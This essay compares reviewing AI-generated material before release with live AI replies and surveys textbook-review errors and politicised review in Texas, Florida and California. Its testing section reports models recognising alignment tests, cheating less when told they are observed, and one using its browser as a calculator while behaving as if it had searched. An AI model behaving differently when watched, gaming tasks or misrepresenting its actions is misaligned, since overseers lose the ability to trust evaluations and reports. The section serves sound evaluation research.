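# AI content reviewed before release compared with live AI responses

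## Two ways to release AI output, and how to compare them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong and occasionally harmful. An organisation that uses one to write for the public has to decide whether a person reads the text before the user does. It can produce fixed material in advance, have people review it and publish only what passes, or it can let the model answer each user live. Publishers, schools, hospitals and toy makers have tried one or the other, and some have settled on arrangements in between. Review before release is much older than AI, and school textbooks have the longest record of it.

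Both methods let some errors through. Reviewers miss some, and those reach everyone who opens the page. A live model can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but the user is the first person to read its answer.

### Four forms of release

Batch generation means producing a fixed set of AI material in advance so that people can vet it before anyone uses it. In vetting, reviewers check each item and can reject or change it. A publisher might have a model write a thousand arithmetic exercises and pay a teacher to check them all before they go into a workbook.

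In live generation, a model writes a new response each time a user asks for one, as ChatGPT does when someone asks how to get wine out of a carpet. Many live services add a runtime filter, software that checks a user's input or a model's output during use and can block it. A scripted chatbot looks much the same on a screen, but it only selects from replies that people wrote in advance, so reviewers can vet its text before release, as they can a workbook's.

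Two forms mix these methods. In one, per-message approval, a model drafts each message live and a person approves, edits or replaces it before it goes out, as when a doctor checks a drafted reply to a patient's email. A person reads everything, as in vetting, but each message they check goes to only one recipient.

In the other mixed form, AI writes live answers from vetted material. One example is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes it as a "retrieval-augmented generation" system, in which software searches the government's published guidance for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. No official reads the answer before the user does, although officials have approved the guidance it draws on.

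LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered that none would be due. But tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may well owe tax. The chatbot gave this wrong answer even though it draws only on official guidance, more than 80,000 pages of it. LITRG reported the exchange in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), when the chatbot had been public for about a month.

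### Checking the text and testing the model

A reviewer who vets a workbook may miss a mistake, but reads exactly what pupils will read. Nobody can review a live model's replies this way, because they do not exist yet. Testers instead ask the model a sample of questions, grade the answers and infer how well it will answer others.

The GOV.UK Chat pilots show the difference in scale. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that in the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, fewer than one in twenty. Across its testing, the team saw accuracy rise from 76% to 90%. A sample is good enough to measure errors this common. If the sample is random, a thousand graded answers are enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about two percentage points either way.

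Rare errors are much harder to find this way. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, pointed out. If reply number *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of going wrong, the probability that at least one of *n* replies goes wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

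If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each reply, a test of 1,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but 50 million replies would contain about 50 cases. Even if the test finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence limit, which would mean 150,000 bad replies in 50 million.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the risk of bad behaviour over more queries than they had tested. Instead of recording only whether a test query produced the behaviour, they measured its probability, which is often small but not zero. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew. The researchers put the probabilities on a double-logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line to the ten highest and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000,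 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough for a developer to judge whether to worry, but it gives much less assurance than reading the text itself.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then ran the same graders on real traffic after release to check their forecasts. The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the team forecast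 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 but found 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce. The limit set by sample size is harder to overcome. They noted that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance that it would is roughly one in ten). Measuring rare outputs directly takes enormous samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding such outputs, drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, which was feasible partly because the model was very small.

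All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same under test as in use, but recent models put that assumption in doubt. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

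A model's suspicion that it is being tested need not spoil the test. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) raises the concern that if the model acts on that suspicion, the results may no longer carry over to real use. It adds that the test remains a reasonable picture of deployment if ordinary tasks prompt the same suspicion as often as test tasks do. So far the rates have been far apart. Williams and colleagues found explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests of GPT-5.2, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in their simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

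How much models change their behaviour is less clear. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. But it gave little or no indication of how far the behaviour moved or in which direction, an objection cheema (2026) raised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did find a direction in a small experiment. In a task built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

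Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. So a tester cannot just assume that models behave better in tests and add a safety margin to correct for it. Vetting avoids this problem because a finished exercise stays the same whatever the model suspected when it wrote it.

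### Counting bad exposures

To find out which form puts fewer errors in front of people, one has to count exposures, where an exposure is one user seeing one item or reply once. YouTube measures rule-breaking videos this way. It samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and estimates the share of all views that went to videos that break the rules, a method described in Google's *Transparency Report*. A rule-breaking video that nobody watches adds nothing to the figure. When YouTube (2021) introduced the measure, the latest result was 16 to 18 views per 10,000.

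Suppose that an organisation releases *N* items and users view each one *k* times. A share *e* of the items is wrong, and reviewers find and correct a share *d* of the wrong ones. That share *d* is the detection rate, and an error still present after review and release is an escaped error. Then

bad exposures from a vetted batch = *N* · *k* · *e* · (1 − *d*)

For a live service that gives *Q* replies, with an error rate *e*′ and a runtime filter that catches a share *f* of the bad ones,

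bad exposures from live replies = *Q* · *e*′ · (1 − *f*)

In an invented example, a company generates 10,000 items, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Review catches 80% of the wrong items and misses 40. At 5,000 views per item, those 40 produce 200,000 bad exposures out of 50 million views. A rival service gives 50 million live replies, of which 250,000 (0.5%) are wrong. Its filter stops half of those, leaving 125,000 bad exposures, which is fewer than the reviewed content produces.

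The result depends entirely on the inputs, which favor the live model by giving it a quarter of the batch's raw error rate. At the batch's 2% error rate, the live model would produce 500,000 bad exposures. The useful comparison is between *e*(1 − *d*) and *e*′(1 − *f*), the error rates that remain after review and after filtering. In the example, these are 0.4% for the batch and 0.25% for the live model. Reviewers would have to catch more than 87.5% of the errors, instead of 80%, to bring the batch's rate below the live model's.

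The batch can also produce fewer bad exposures than the live service if the company takes bad items down early. If it withdraws each of the 40 after 500 views, bad exposures fall from 200,000 to 20,000, well below the live figure. Withdrawing each item at any point before 3,125 views would keep the total below that figure. YouTube reported in 2021 that it removed 75% of rule-breaking videos before they reached ten views, so very early removal is possible, at least where automated systems do most of the detecting.

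The batch has an even greater advantage in labour. At 10 minutes an item, vetting 10,000 items takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the live service switched to per-message approval and a person spent only 10 seconds on each of the 50 million replies, the work would take about 139,000 hours, or more than 80 people for a year. Ten seconds also leaves little time to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. The advantage depends on how often people reuse an item. Ten minutes is sixty times 10 seconds, so on these figures vetting takes less reviewer time per view only if the average item gets more than 60 views.

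### What the formulas leave out

The formulas give every error the same weight, so a misspelt word and a wrong dose of medicine each count once per viewer. Published accuracy figures can also hide differences in severity. The Government Digital Service found that when assessors marked an answer from GOV.UK Chat as inaccurate, the chatbot had often answered part of the question correctly and missed the rest. The answer about the gifted house was a different sort of failure, and could have left someone with an unexpected tax bill. A fuller calculation would weight each type of error by the harm it does and use a separate detection rate for each, since reviewers who are good at spotting typing errors may be poor at spotting false claims.

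The average number of views also hides large differences between items. If one of the 40 escaped errors is in an item with 500,000 views, it does more damage than the other 39 together at 5,000 views each. A publisher with limited time would benefit from having its most popular items read twice.

The arithmetic leaves out coverage, the share of users' needs that a fixed stock can meet. The example treats 50 million views of prepared items as equivalent to 50 million replies to particular questions, which favors the batch. A pupil stuck on a step that no exercise covers gets no help from the workbook, and may turn to an open chatbot whose mistakes the publisher never counts. Restricting a live model to vetted sources also reduces coverage. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and by design it declines those outside government guidance. Review can reduce coverage too,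 if reviewers reject sound material. Sometimes they do so on purpose, as in political capture, where whoever controls a quality review uses it to impose their views. The value of *d* does not reflect political capture.

In the example, time affects only the number of views, 500 in this case. Some happen before anyone notices the error, and the rest happen during the correction time, which runs from the discovery of an escaped error to its removal from use. The correction time can be as short as minutes for a website, but for a printed workbook it may last until the next edition, in which case the relevant figure is 200,000.

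The discovery of errors depends on how many people see each one. In the batch, 5,000 people see the same mistake, so they may all learn the same false fact, but any of them can report it. Suppose one viewer in 500 does, which is again an invented figure. The first report then arrives after 500 views on average, and one correction protects everyone who comes later. At the same rate, the live service's 125,000 bad replies would produce 250 reports, each about a reply that only one person saw. Fixing that reply helps nobody else, so the operator has to work out whether the model would make the same mistake for the next person who asks, change the model or its filter, and test a sample again.

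## Errors that passed textbook review in California and Texas, 1964 to 1999

Texas, California and Florida vet textbooks at state level before schools buy them with public money, a process called adoption. *Textbook Selection* (2002), a House Research Organization briefing for the Texas House of Representatives, describes how this works in Texas. The State Board of Education, which has 15 elected members, gives at least two years' notice that it wants new books in a subject, and publishers submit books for review. Review panels, made up mostly of teachers, compare each book with the state curriculum and note factual errors. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the process, can also hire university staff to check facts, and members of the public can point out errors at a hearing. A publisher that disagrees can argue its case before the state's education commissioner. After the board votes,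 publishers have about six months to make the agreed corrections, and the agency checks the finished books when they ship.

Approval in Texas was worth a lot to a publisher. In 2002 the state paid the full price of any book on its approved lists and at most 70% of the price of any other. Publishers generally found it uneconomical to produce separate versions for the three big adoption states, so the rest of the country usually got the edition that passed there. Texas signed contracts for six years and normally extended them by two, so eight pupils in turn might use the same copy of a history book. An error that the review missed would stay in the book for all of them unless someone pasted in a correction.

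### A blank book in California

The physicist Richard Feynman joined California's Curriculum Commission in 1964, when it was choosing arithmetic books for the first eight grades. He wrote in *New Textbooks for the "New" Mathematics* (1965) that he read everything publishers had submitted, which filled 18 feet of shelf space and weighed 500 pounds. Many of the books the state later adopted still had faults he described in that article. He explained that the commission could choose only from what publishers sent, and few of those books were good. It recommended supplementary books to make up for the main ones' weaknesses, but the state could not afford most of them.

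Feynman's *Judging Books by Their Covers* (1999), a reprinted chapter of his 1985 memoir, contains the more famous story. Feynman recalled that the other commissioners gave copies of the books to teachers and administrators in their districts, collected ratings and averaged them. At his first meeting, they asked for his opinion of one book in a set of three, but he had never received it. A man from the book depository explained that the publisher had missed the deadline and sent in covers with blank pages between them. Six of the ten commissioners had reported a rating for the book anyway, and its average was slightly higher than those of the other two.

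Feynman guessed that busy people put down a number because they assume somebody else is reading the book properly. He compared the method to estimating the length of the Emperor of China's nose by averaging guesses from people across the country who have never seen him. Averaging works well when everyone has looked and their errors are small and in different directions. If nobody has looked, it only makes the guess seem more precise. Only six commissioners had reported on this book, while eight or nine had reported on most of the others. That was a clue, but the average didn't show it.

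This account is one man's recollection, published about twenty years after the event, and Feynman liked a good story. The memoir gives the books' weight as 300 pounds and their shelf length as 17 feet, while the 1965 article gives 500 pounds and 18 feet, though the memoir's figures may describe a first delivery. The editor of The Textbook Letter, a newsletter hostile to state adoption, reprinted the chapter and knew of no other case of officials giving high marks to a blank book, but he said everything else in the account was familiar.

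Feynman also described a book that gave temperatures for green and violet stars, which do not exist, and then asked pupils to add up the temperatures of all the stars that a boy and his father could see. A teacher who checked only the arithmetic could pass that exercise, because it takes some physics to see that the total means nothing. A science book showed a wind-up toy, a car and a boy on a bicycle, and explained all of them with the sentence "Energy makes it go." Feynman, who had left the commission by then, objected at a public meeting that this taught children only a word. His successor replied that 65 engineers at an aircraft company had approved the book, and the board adopted it.

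### Texas, 1991 to 1992

The errors in Texas's history books are much better documented. In March 1990 the state called for new American history textbooks and gave publishers twelve months to deliver samples. The public then had barely two months to inspect them. Salvucci (1992), a historian who had submitted testimony to the state hearings, wrote in *Getting the Facts Straight* that this timetable had worsened the publishers' quality control problems.

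The publishers had corrected more than 2,000 errors before November 1991, according to Christianity Today, an American evangelical magazine. A state committee, mostly classroom teachers and school administrators, also found some mistakes and told the publishers to correct them. It then recommended that the board adopt the books, as Viadero reported in *Texas Board Delays Decision on Error-Filled History Texts* (1991).

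The board then received a list of 231 more errors. The historian Neal Frey had compiled it for Mel and Norma Gabler, a couple from east Texas who had spent decades criticising schoolbooks from a conservative standpoint. Mel Gabler later admitted that they had hoped the errors would draw attention to their moral and political objections. Board member Jane Nelson said she had verified most of the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Up in Arms Over Errors in Textbooks*.

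More than half of the errors were wrong dates, but others misstated what happened. One book described Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a successful intercontinental missile, and another stated that American troops led the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which Cuban exiles had led. Another error had Napoleon winning the battle of Waterloo. In one teacher's edition, a model answer about the Korean War falsely stated that the United States "easily settled the conflict by using the bomb." The publisher's editorial vice president told Viadero that the words "could have" had dropped out of the sentence.

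The board postponed its vote and gave the publishers until 16 December to find every remaining error and sign "certificates of accuracy". Four of the five signed, but the Glencoe division of Macmillan/McGraw-Hill declined because it did not have enough time to check properly. The companies and the state education department found thousands more errors. In January the Gablers reported over 160 errors that those checks had missed, including a statement that Lincoln's proclamation freeing the slaves took effect in 1963.

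The board still approved the books, by 12 votes to 2, on condition that the publishers correct more than 3,700 errors and pay a fine. Viadero (1992), in *Texas Board Fines Publishers Over Error-Filled Textbooks*, gave the fine as $223,000 and reported a warning that fines would triple after 24 January. In August, Viadero put the January penalty at $647,000. Rejecting the books would have had drawbacks too. Officials wanted them in classrooms by the autumn because people generally thought them better than the ones in use, and Salvucci, who had studied both sets, found the new ones far better on Mexico and Mexican Americans.

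Christianity Today counted a total of 5,200 errors after the outside checks and the Gablers' further reading. Texas gave the history books final approval early in 1992, after one more round of corrections. In February 2026, the Texas education board approved nearly as many corrections to the state's own Bluebonnet Learning lessons, as Edison reported in *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum* (2026).

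In July the board discovered that 27 new titles still contained errors, although their publishers had certified them as error-free. Some were the same history books, and others covered subjects from geometry to office skills. Viadero (1992) reported in *Texas Assesses $860,000 in New Fines For Textbook Errors* that ten publishers would pay $3,000 for each factual error and $1,000 for each technical one. The $860,000 total therefore represents between 287 and 860 errors. Carolyn Crawford, who chaired the board, did not think the errors would seriously mislead anyone. She was bothered that publishers had promised corrections and then left them out of the printed books, so some errors caught in review still reached print.

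That autumn, with the history books already in schools, the Gablers reported another 512 errors in them. One book placed Hawaii on the Pacific Rim, though the islands are in the middle of the ocean. Another stated that the House of Representatives had voted to impeach President Nixon, when only its judiciary committee had voted to recommend impeachment. Crawford said the state would impose more fines if the findings proved correct.

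### What the publishers replied

Most publishers paid without resisting, but they disputed the count. They pointed out that the state had counted some errors twice, once in the pupils' edition and once in the teacher's. Other "errors" were changes that the publishers had requested and then decided against. They also objected to a demand that they supply errata sheets, lists of corrections for schools to paste into the books, at 50 cents a copy. Their lawyer, Joe Bill Watkins, wanted the board to consider "the cost of perfection" and said that the affair proved perfection impossible.

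The objections to the error count had some merit. According to Salvucci, experts and publishers estimated that 90% to 99% of the 3,700 errors were typographical, which would leave between 37 and 370 serious ones. At least one correction was misleading. A Dallas newspaper, drawing on the Gablers' findings, faulted a book for dating the Emancipation Proclamation to September 1862 and said the correct date was 1 January 1863, but Lincoln issued it in September and it took effect in January. Salvucci also thought that the search for factual errors had displaced any discussion of whether the books explained history well. She wrote that no board member ever asked how historians choose between conflicting facts.

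Texas addressed part of the complaint in a rule proposed in the Texas Register's *Volume 19, Number 41* (1994). The rule would count an error once even if it appeared in both editions. It would distinguish "substantial" errors, which would interfere with a pupil's learning, from technical ones, and charge more for errors found later. A substantial error would cost $300 if found before adoption, $1,000 after adoption and $3,000 after the deadline for corrected samples. A publisher that left in a substantial error already listed for correction would pay $10,000. Errors that publishers had reported themselves in advance would not count towards the penalties, which would give publishers a reason to find and report errors early.

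### What share of the errors did review find?

The Texas figures allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers caught. If the tally of 5,200 includes the 2,000 or so early corrections, and all 512 of the late errors were real, then people had found 5,712 errors by the end of 1992. The checks before November 1991 caught about 35% of them, and all the rounds before the books shipped caught about 91%.

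On those assumptions, both percentages are upper limits, because the total of 5,712 leaves out errors that nobody noticed. If the books held another 1,000 of those, the first checks found 30% of the errors and all the rounds together found 77%. Nothing in the record rules out another 1,000, since each time someone new read the books carefully, the list grew by hundreds or thousands.

The assumptions are less certain than the arithmetic. The 2,000 early corrections and the 3,700 errors of January add up to 5,700, which is more than the tally, so the counts must overlap or follow different rules. If the tally leaves out the early corrections, the first checks found 26% of the known errors and all the rounds found 93%. If half of the 512 late errors were false alarms, the share found by all the rounds would be 95%. Under any of these assumptions, the first checks found well under half of the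 known errors, and the committee based its recommendation on those checks.

These percentages mostly show how often misprints were caught, because misprints made up most of the errors. The counts do not allow a separate rate for serious mistakes. Frey's list suggests that the committee was poor at finding them, since it had passed the description of Sputnik as a missile and the error about the bombing of Korea. Frey was one reader, but he knew history and had been looking for errors, while the committee's main task was to decide whether the books met the state's content standards.

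### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

One reviewer's list of errors is weak evidence of how many remain, because a long list may come from a careful reader or a terrible book. Two reviewers can provide an estimate of the number remaining if they work separately and keep separate lists.

In an invented example, Anna finds 60 errors in a workbook and Ben finds 50, with 30 errors on both lists. Ben found 30 of Anna's 60, so he seems to catch about half of all errors. If his 50 are half of the total, the workbook has about 100. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they both missed about 20.

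In general, if the text has *T* errors, the first reviewer catches a share *p* of them and the second a share *q*, then their lists have about *pT* and *qT* entries. If they work independently, about *pqT* errors are on both. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap leaves the total:

*T* ≈ *ab* / *c*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that each reviewer found and *c* is the number that both found. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, supplied a proof that the estimate becomes proportionally more accurate as the number of errors grows, given independent reviewers who each have a fixed chance of spotting any error. In a text with only 100 errors, luck still matters. With Anna's and Ben's detection rates, the estimate would typically be off by about eight.

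Ecologists count animals the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers borrowed the method to decide whether code needs another inspection. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two-person inspections and found that a variant of the formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice. They also cited a literature review in which software inspections caught only 57% of defects on average, so textbook reviewers are not alone in missing many errors.

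The weak point is the assumption that every error is equally easy to spot. For most readers "adn" and "hte" are far easier to recognise than some other misprints, as *Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* points out, and the green stars were harder still. Suppose now that a book has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. On average, this happens:

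| | Errors in the book | Found by Anna | Found by Ben | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. Anna and Ben have found 66 different ones, so they would conclude that about 8 remain, but 34 do, nearly all of them hard to find. The estimate is too low because both are good at finding the same easy errors, and the more their lists overlap, the lower the estimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) tested such estimates on real software inspections and found that they can be substantially too low when there are too few inspectors. If Anna checks dates and Ben checks grammar, the estimate will instead be too high, because they will find few of the same errors.

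So the estimate is most useful as a warning that errors remain. If two similar reviewers produce lists with little in common, there are probably many more errors to find, but a large overlap is weak evidence that the text is clean. It also helps to choose reviewers who know different things, since a second arithmetic teacher would probably miss the green stars just as the first did.

Texas could not have used the method on the lists it had. Its reviewers read the books one after another, with corrections in between, and the Gablers reported only errors that earlier checks had missed, so the lists had no overlap to count. Two independent readings of the same draft in the spring of 1991 would have given the board an early estimate of how many errors the books contained, and would have required only one extra reader per book.

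### Reviewer hours

Readers cost money, though, and so does finding people who know the subject. In 1999 California tried panels of volunteers, mainly scholars in relevant fields, to check whether books were accurate and met the state's new standards. Manzo (1999) reported in *States Setting Strategies To Reduce Mistakes in Textbooks* that the mathematicians found hundreds of errors, from a missing equals sign to a muddled explanation of the quadratic equation. One 200-page text had errors on 50 pages. The state recommended fewer than 40% of the mathematics books publishers submitted.

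Publishers responded much as they had in Texas. Rick Blake of the Association of American Publishers said a few mistakes will inevitably slip through, because a book may run to 1,200 pages and contain tens of thousands of facts. He is partly right, since a book with 30,000 facts that is 99.9% accurate still has 30 errors. But a short mathematics book with errors on a quarter of its pages has more than a few mistakes.

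California still had 330 items to review over the following year, more than six a week, including teachers' manuals, workbooks and software. Organising the panels was costing the state over $500,000, even though the reviewers were volunteers. If three scholars each spent 40 hours on every item, a modest allowance for a full textbook, the work would take almost 40,000 hours, equivalent to more than 20 people working full time for a year.

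Recent figures for reviewers' time come from EdReports, an American non-profit organisation that has published reviews of school materials since 2015. Districts with more than 15 million pupils in total have used its reviews, according to Walsh (2026) in *Leader Says EdReports Is 'Evolving' and Still Critical for Curriculum Review*. EdReports does not approve books, and its reviewers have a broader job than looking for errors, as they judge how well materials fit teaching standards and work in a classroom. According to EdReports (2024), each reviewer spends an average of 150 hours over about six months on a report covering three grades. More recently, EdReports has asked reviewers for five to ten hours a week and said that most reviews take three to four months, or roughly 65 to 170 hours in total (*Become a Reviewer*).

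LA School Report found that EdReports reviewers work in teams of five and each earn up to nearly $3,000 a review. At 150 hours per reviewer, that is at most about $20 an hour. Each review covers three grades, so a team spends 250 hours per grade. EdReports has completed more than 1,100 grade-level reports in English, mathematics and science, which would have taken about 275,000 hours of reading and discussion if that average held throughout.

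That effort has covered 97% of the known market for full English and mathematics programmes, but keeping the reviews current is harder. EdReports introduced a new scoring system in November 2024 after criticism of its methods, but had no plan to revisit its earlier reviews (APM Reports, 2025). Districts that look up an older review therefore see a score from the system that EdReports has replaced.

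The books are also changing faster. When EdReports set out its strategy for 2026 to 2029, it noted that publishers now update their products continuously and increasingly use AI to do it, and conceded that independent information "does not always keep pace". Before starting a review, EdReports makes sure that the publisher is not revising the materials significantly. A publisher that revises every month may never meet that condition, or may meet it and then change the text before the reviewers finish. EdReports aims to go faster "without sacrificing trust", according to its *Trusted Signals at the Speed of the Market* (2026), and its new chief executive, Lewis Ferebee, told Walsh that it was looking at technology to help with the reviews.

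## Political control of review: Texas, Florida, Japan and AI models

The Texas committee that passed a book calling Sputnik a missile missed the mistake. Review can also go wrong because the people in charge want something other than accuracy. They may write the criteria to suit their views, appoint reviewers who share those views, or overrule reviewers who don't. Publishers who expect objections may cut material before anyone asks them to.

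### Texas: what counts as a factual error

Until 1995 the Texas State Board of Education had wide freedom to reject books for their content. It had fought publishers over evolution, sex education, stories in literature anthologies and words in dictionaries, according to the House Research Organization. That year the legislature rewrote the state's education law. The first version of the bill would have taken textbook selection away from the board. The version that passed limited the board to checking that books met physical standards, contained no factual errors and covered the state curriculum. A book that covered at least half of the curriculum could go on a second approved list.

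The board soon tested the limits by narrowly passing a rule in July 1996 that set general requirements for textbook content, on condition that the attorney general, Dan Morales, found it lawful. Morales found it unlawful, and it never took effect. His critics cited a section of the education code that requires the board to "foster" the teaching of the free enterprise system and includes patriotism among the purposes of schooling. Morales replied that the code did not define "foster" and that the section gave the board no mandate to censor books.

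But the board still wrote the curriculum and could decide what its words meant. In 2000 it was reviewing first-grade reading books. The curriculum required "most" words in them to be ones that children could sound out from letters they had learned. Publishers asked the state education agency what "most" meant, and its staff said at least 51%. The board later decided on 80%, and publishers had to add passages at no extra cost to the state. Board members had an educational argument for the higher figure, but they changed the test after the publishers had written their books, and they did so without changing the curriculum's wording.

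The term "factual error" was just as open to interpretation. In 2001 the publisher Jones and Bartlett submitted an environmental science textbook by Daniel Chiras. The agency had paid science faculty at Texas A&M University $80,000 to check that year's science books, and they found more than 1,300 factual errors. According to the Fifth Circuit's 2005 judgment in a later lawsuit, *Chiras v. Miller*, the professors listed possible errors in Chiras's book, the publisher corrected some statements and defended others, and the professors accepted the result. On 26 October the state's education commissioner recommended the book. According to the lawsuit, two conservative think tanks then asked for another hearing. The board held one on 8 November and rejected the book the next day by 10 votes to 5, along party lines.

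The board issued no formal reasons. Its supporters said the book contained egregious errors and was one-sided about acid rain, deforestation and global warming. They wanted science books to drop "alarmist" statements or balance them with facts about the economic benefits of policies that support fossil fuels. Opponents replied that the board was treating omissions as factual errors to regain the control over content that it had lost in 1995. Anyone can check a date, but every textbook leaves out most of what is known about its subject, so a board that counts omissions as errors can find one in any book it dislikes.

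Chiras and a high school student sued for violation of their right to free speech and lost. The appeals court held that a state is speaking when it chooses textbooks and may choose its message, so an author has no right to a place on the list. The student claimed a right to receive the information in the book, but the judges said that even if that right existed, the plaintiffs had not shown that the board's motive was narrowly partisan. The plaintiffs had cited three remarks by board members, only one of them about this book. They had little chance to find more evidence because the trial judge had dismissed the case before any fact-finding, as the San Antonio Current reported.

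Since the case was about free speech, the court did not have to decide whether the book contained errors. It listed the board's four grounds for rejecting a textbook. The fourth was content that clearly conflicts with the code's section on patriotism and free enterprise. Morales had said that this section gave no mandate to censor.

### Who the reviewers are

When Texas was choosing social studies textbooks in 2014, three of the 140 people appointed to the review panels were faculty members at Texas colleges or universities, according to the Texas Freedom Network, an advocacy group critical of the State Board of Education. One panellist was a pastor and former car salesman who was running for the state legislature as a Republican, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Panel Finds 'Serious Flaws' in SBOE-Backed Social Studies Textbooks*.

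The panels had few professors, and so few people equipped to notice a bad historical argument. That shortage does not prove bias, and teachers know better than most professors what a 14-year-old can follow. The Texas Freedom Network then asked ten scholars to read the books. The scholars objected to passages suggesting that Moses had played a major role in the American founding and that democratic government had its roots in the Old Testament.

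The group's president put much of the blame on the curriculum standards the board wrote in 2010. Even the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative think tank, gave those standards a D and called them a "politicized distortion of history". Reviewers who compare a book with a distorted standard will approve it for repeating the distortion, however carefully they read.

Florida's 2022 review of mathematics books left a fuller record of what reviewers thought. The state education department rejected 54 of the 132 books submitted, the highest share in its history. It rejected 28 of those 54 for "prohibited topics or unsolicited strategies", according to Maine Public's *Florida rejects 54 math books, claiming critical race theory appeared in some* (2022). The prohibited topics included critical race theory, an academic approach to how racism works through law, housing and other systems. The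 department also objected to social-emotional learning, which teaches children to handle feelings and get on with others, and to traces of Common Core, a set of standards shared by many states.

The Miami Herald read nearly 6,000 pages of the reviewers' forms. *Florida rejected dozens of math textbooks* (Ceballos and Brugal, 2022) reported that only three of the 125 reviewers had found violations of the state's rule on critical race theory, in four books altogether. Two of the three were a second-year politics student and a civics specialist at Hillsdale College, a conservative college in Michigan. The third was an aerospace engineer who belonged to Moms for Liberty, a group that campaigns for more parental say in schools. She complained that one book discussed climate change "as if it's fact". A department spokeswoman said that all the reviewers were qualified.

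Another fifteen reviewers raised questions about race-related material but still rated the books fair or better on that rule. In all, reviewers raised such concerns about 18 books. The state rejected 13 of them, although most of their reviewers had rated them favourably. The department may have rejected other books over social-emotional learning or because of public comments, which it did not release. The forms therefore cannot explain every rejection, but they show that the state often went against its own reviewers.

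The political question also took time away from the mathematics. The form had more than 100 questions about how well a book met the state's standards, but in 90 of the 516 reviews, reviewers answered only the question about critical race theory, so those reviews would not have reported an error in a book's answer key.

By late May the department had approved 19 of the 54 rejected books, saying that the publishers had removed "woke content", but it gave no examples. Governor Ron DeSantis said that the material in the rejected books was proprietary and would not become public, according to Snopes' *Did Florida Reject Math Textbooks, Citing References to Critical Race Theory?*. The state also pointed out that every core mathematics course still had at least one approved book, as CNN's *Florida rejects 41% of new math textbooks* (2022) reported. Schools would still have no choice among approved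 books for any course that had only one.

### Cuts that publishers make in advance

Publishers make many cuts before a state sees the book. The historian Diane Ravitch, who served in the first Bush administration, collected examples in her book *The Language Police*. According to *Upcoming Ravitch Book Confronts School Textbook 'Language Police'* (Manzo, 2003), publishers and state agencies wrote detailed guidelines against stereotypes and employed panels to apply them. Reviewers treated "snowman" and "Founding Fathers" as gender-biased and objected to pictures of women baking. A California panel ordered a publisher to remove an illustration of a birthday party because it showed a cake, which state guidelines did not count as nutritious.

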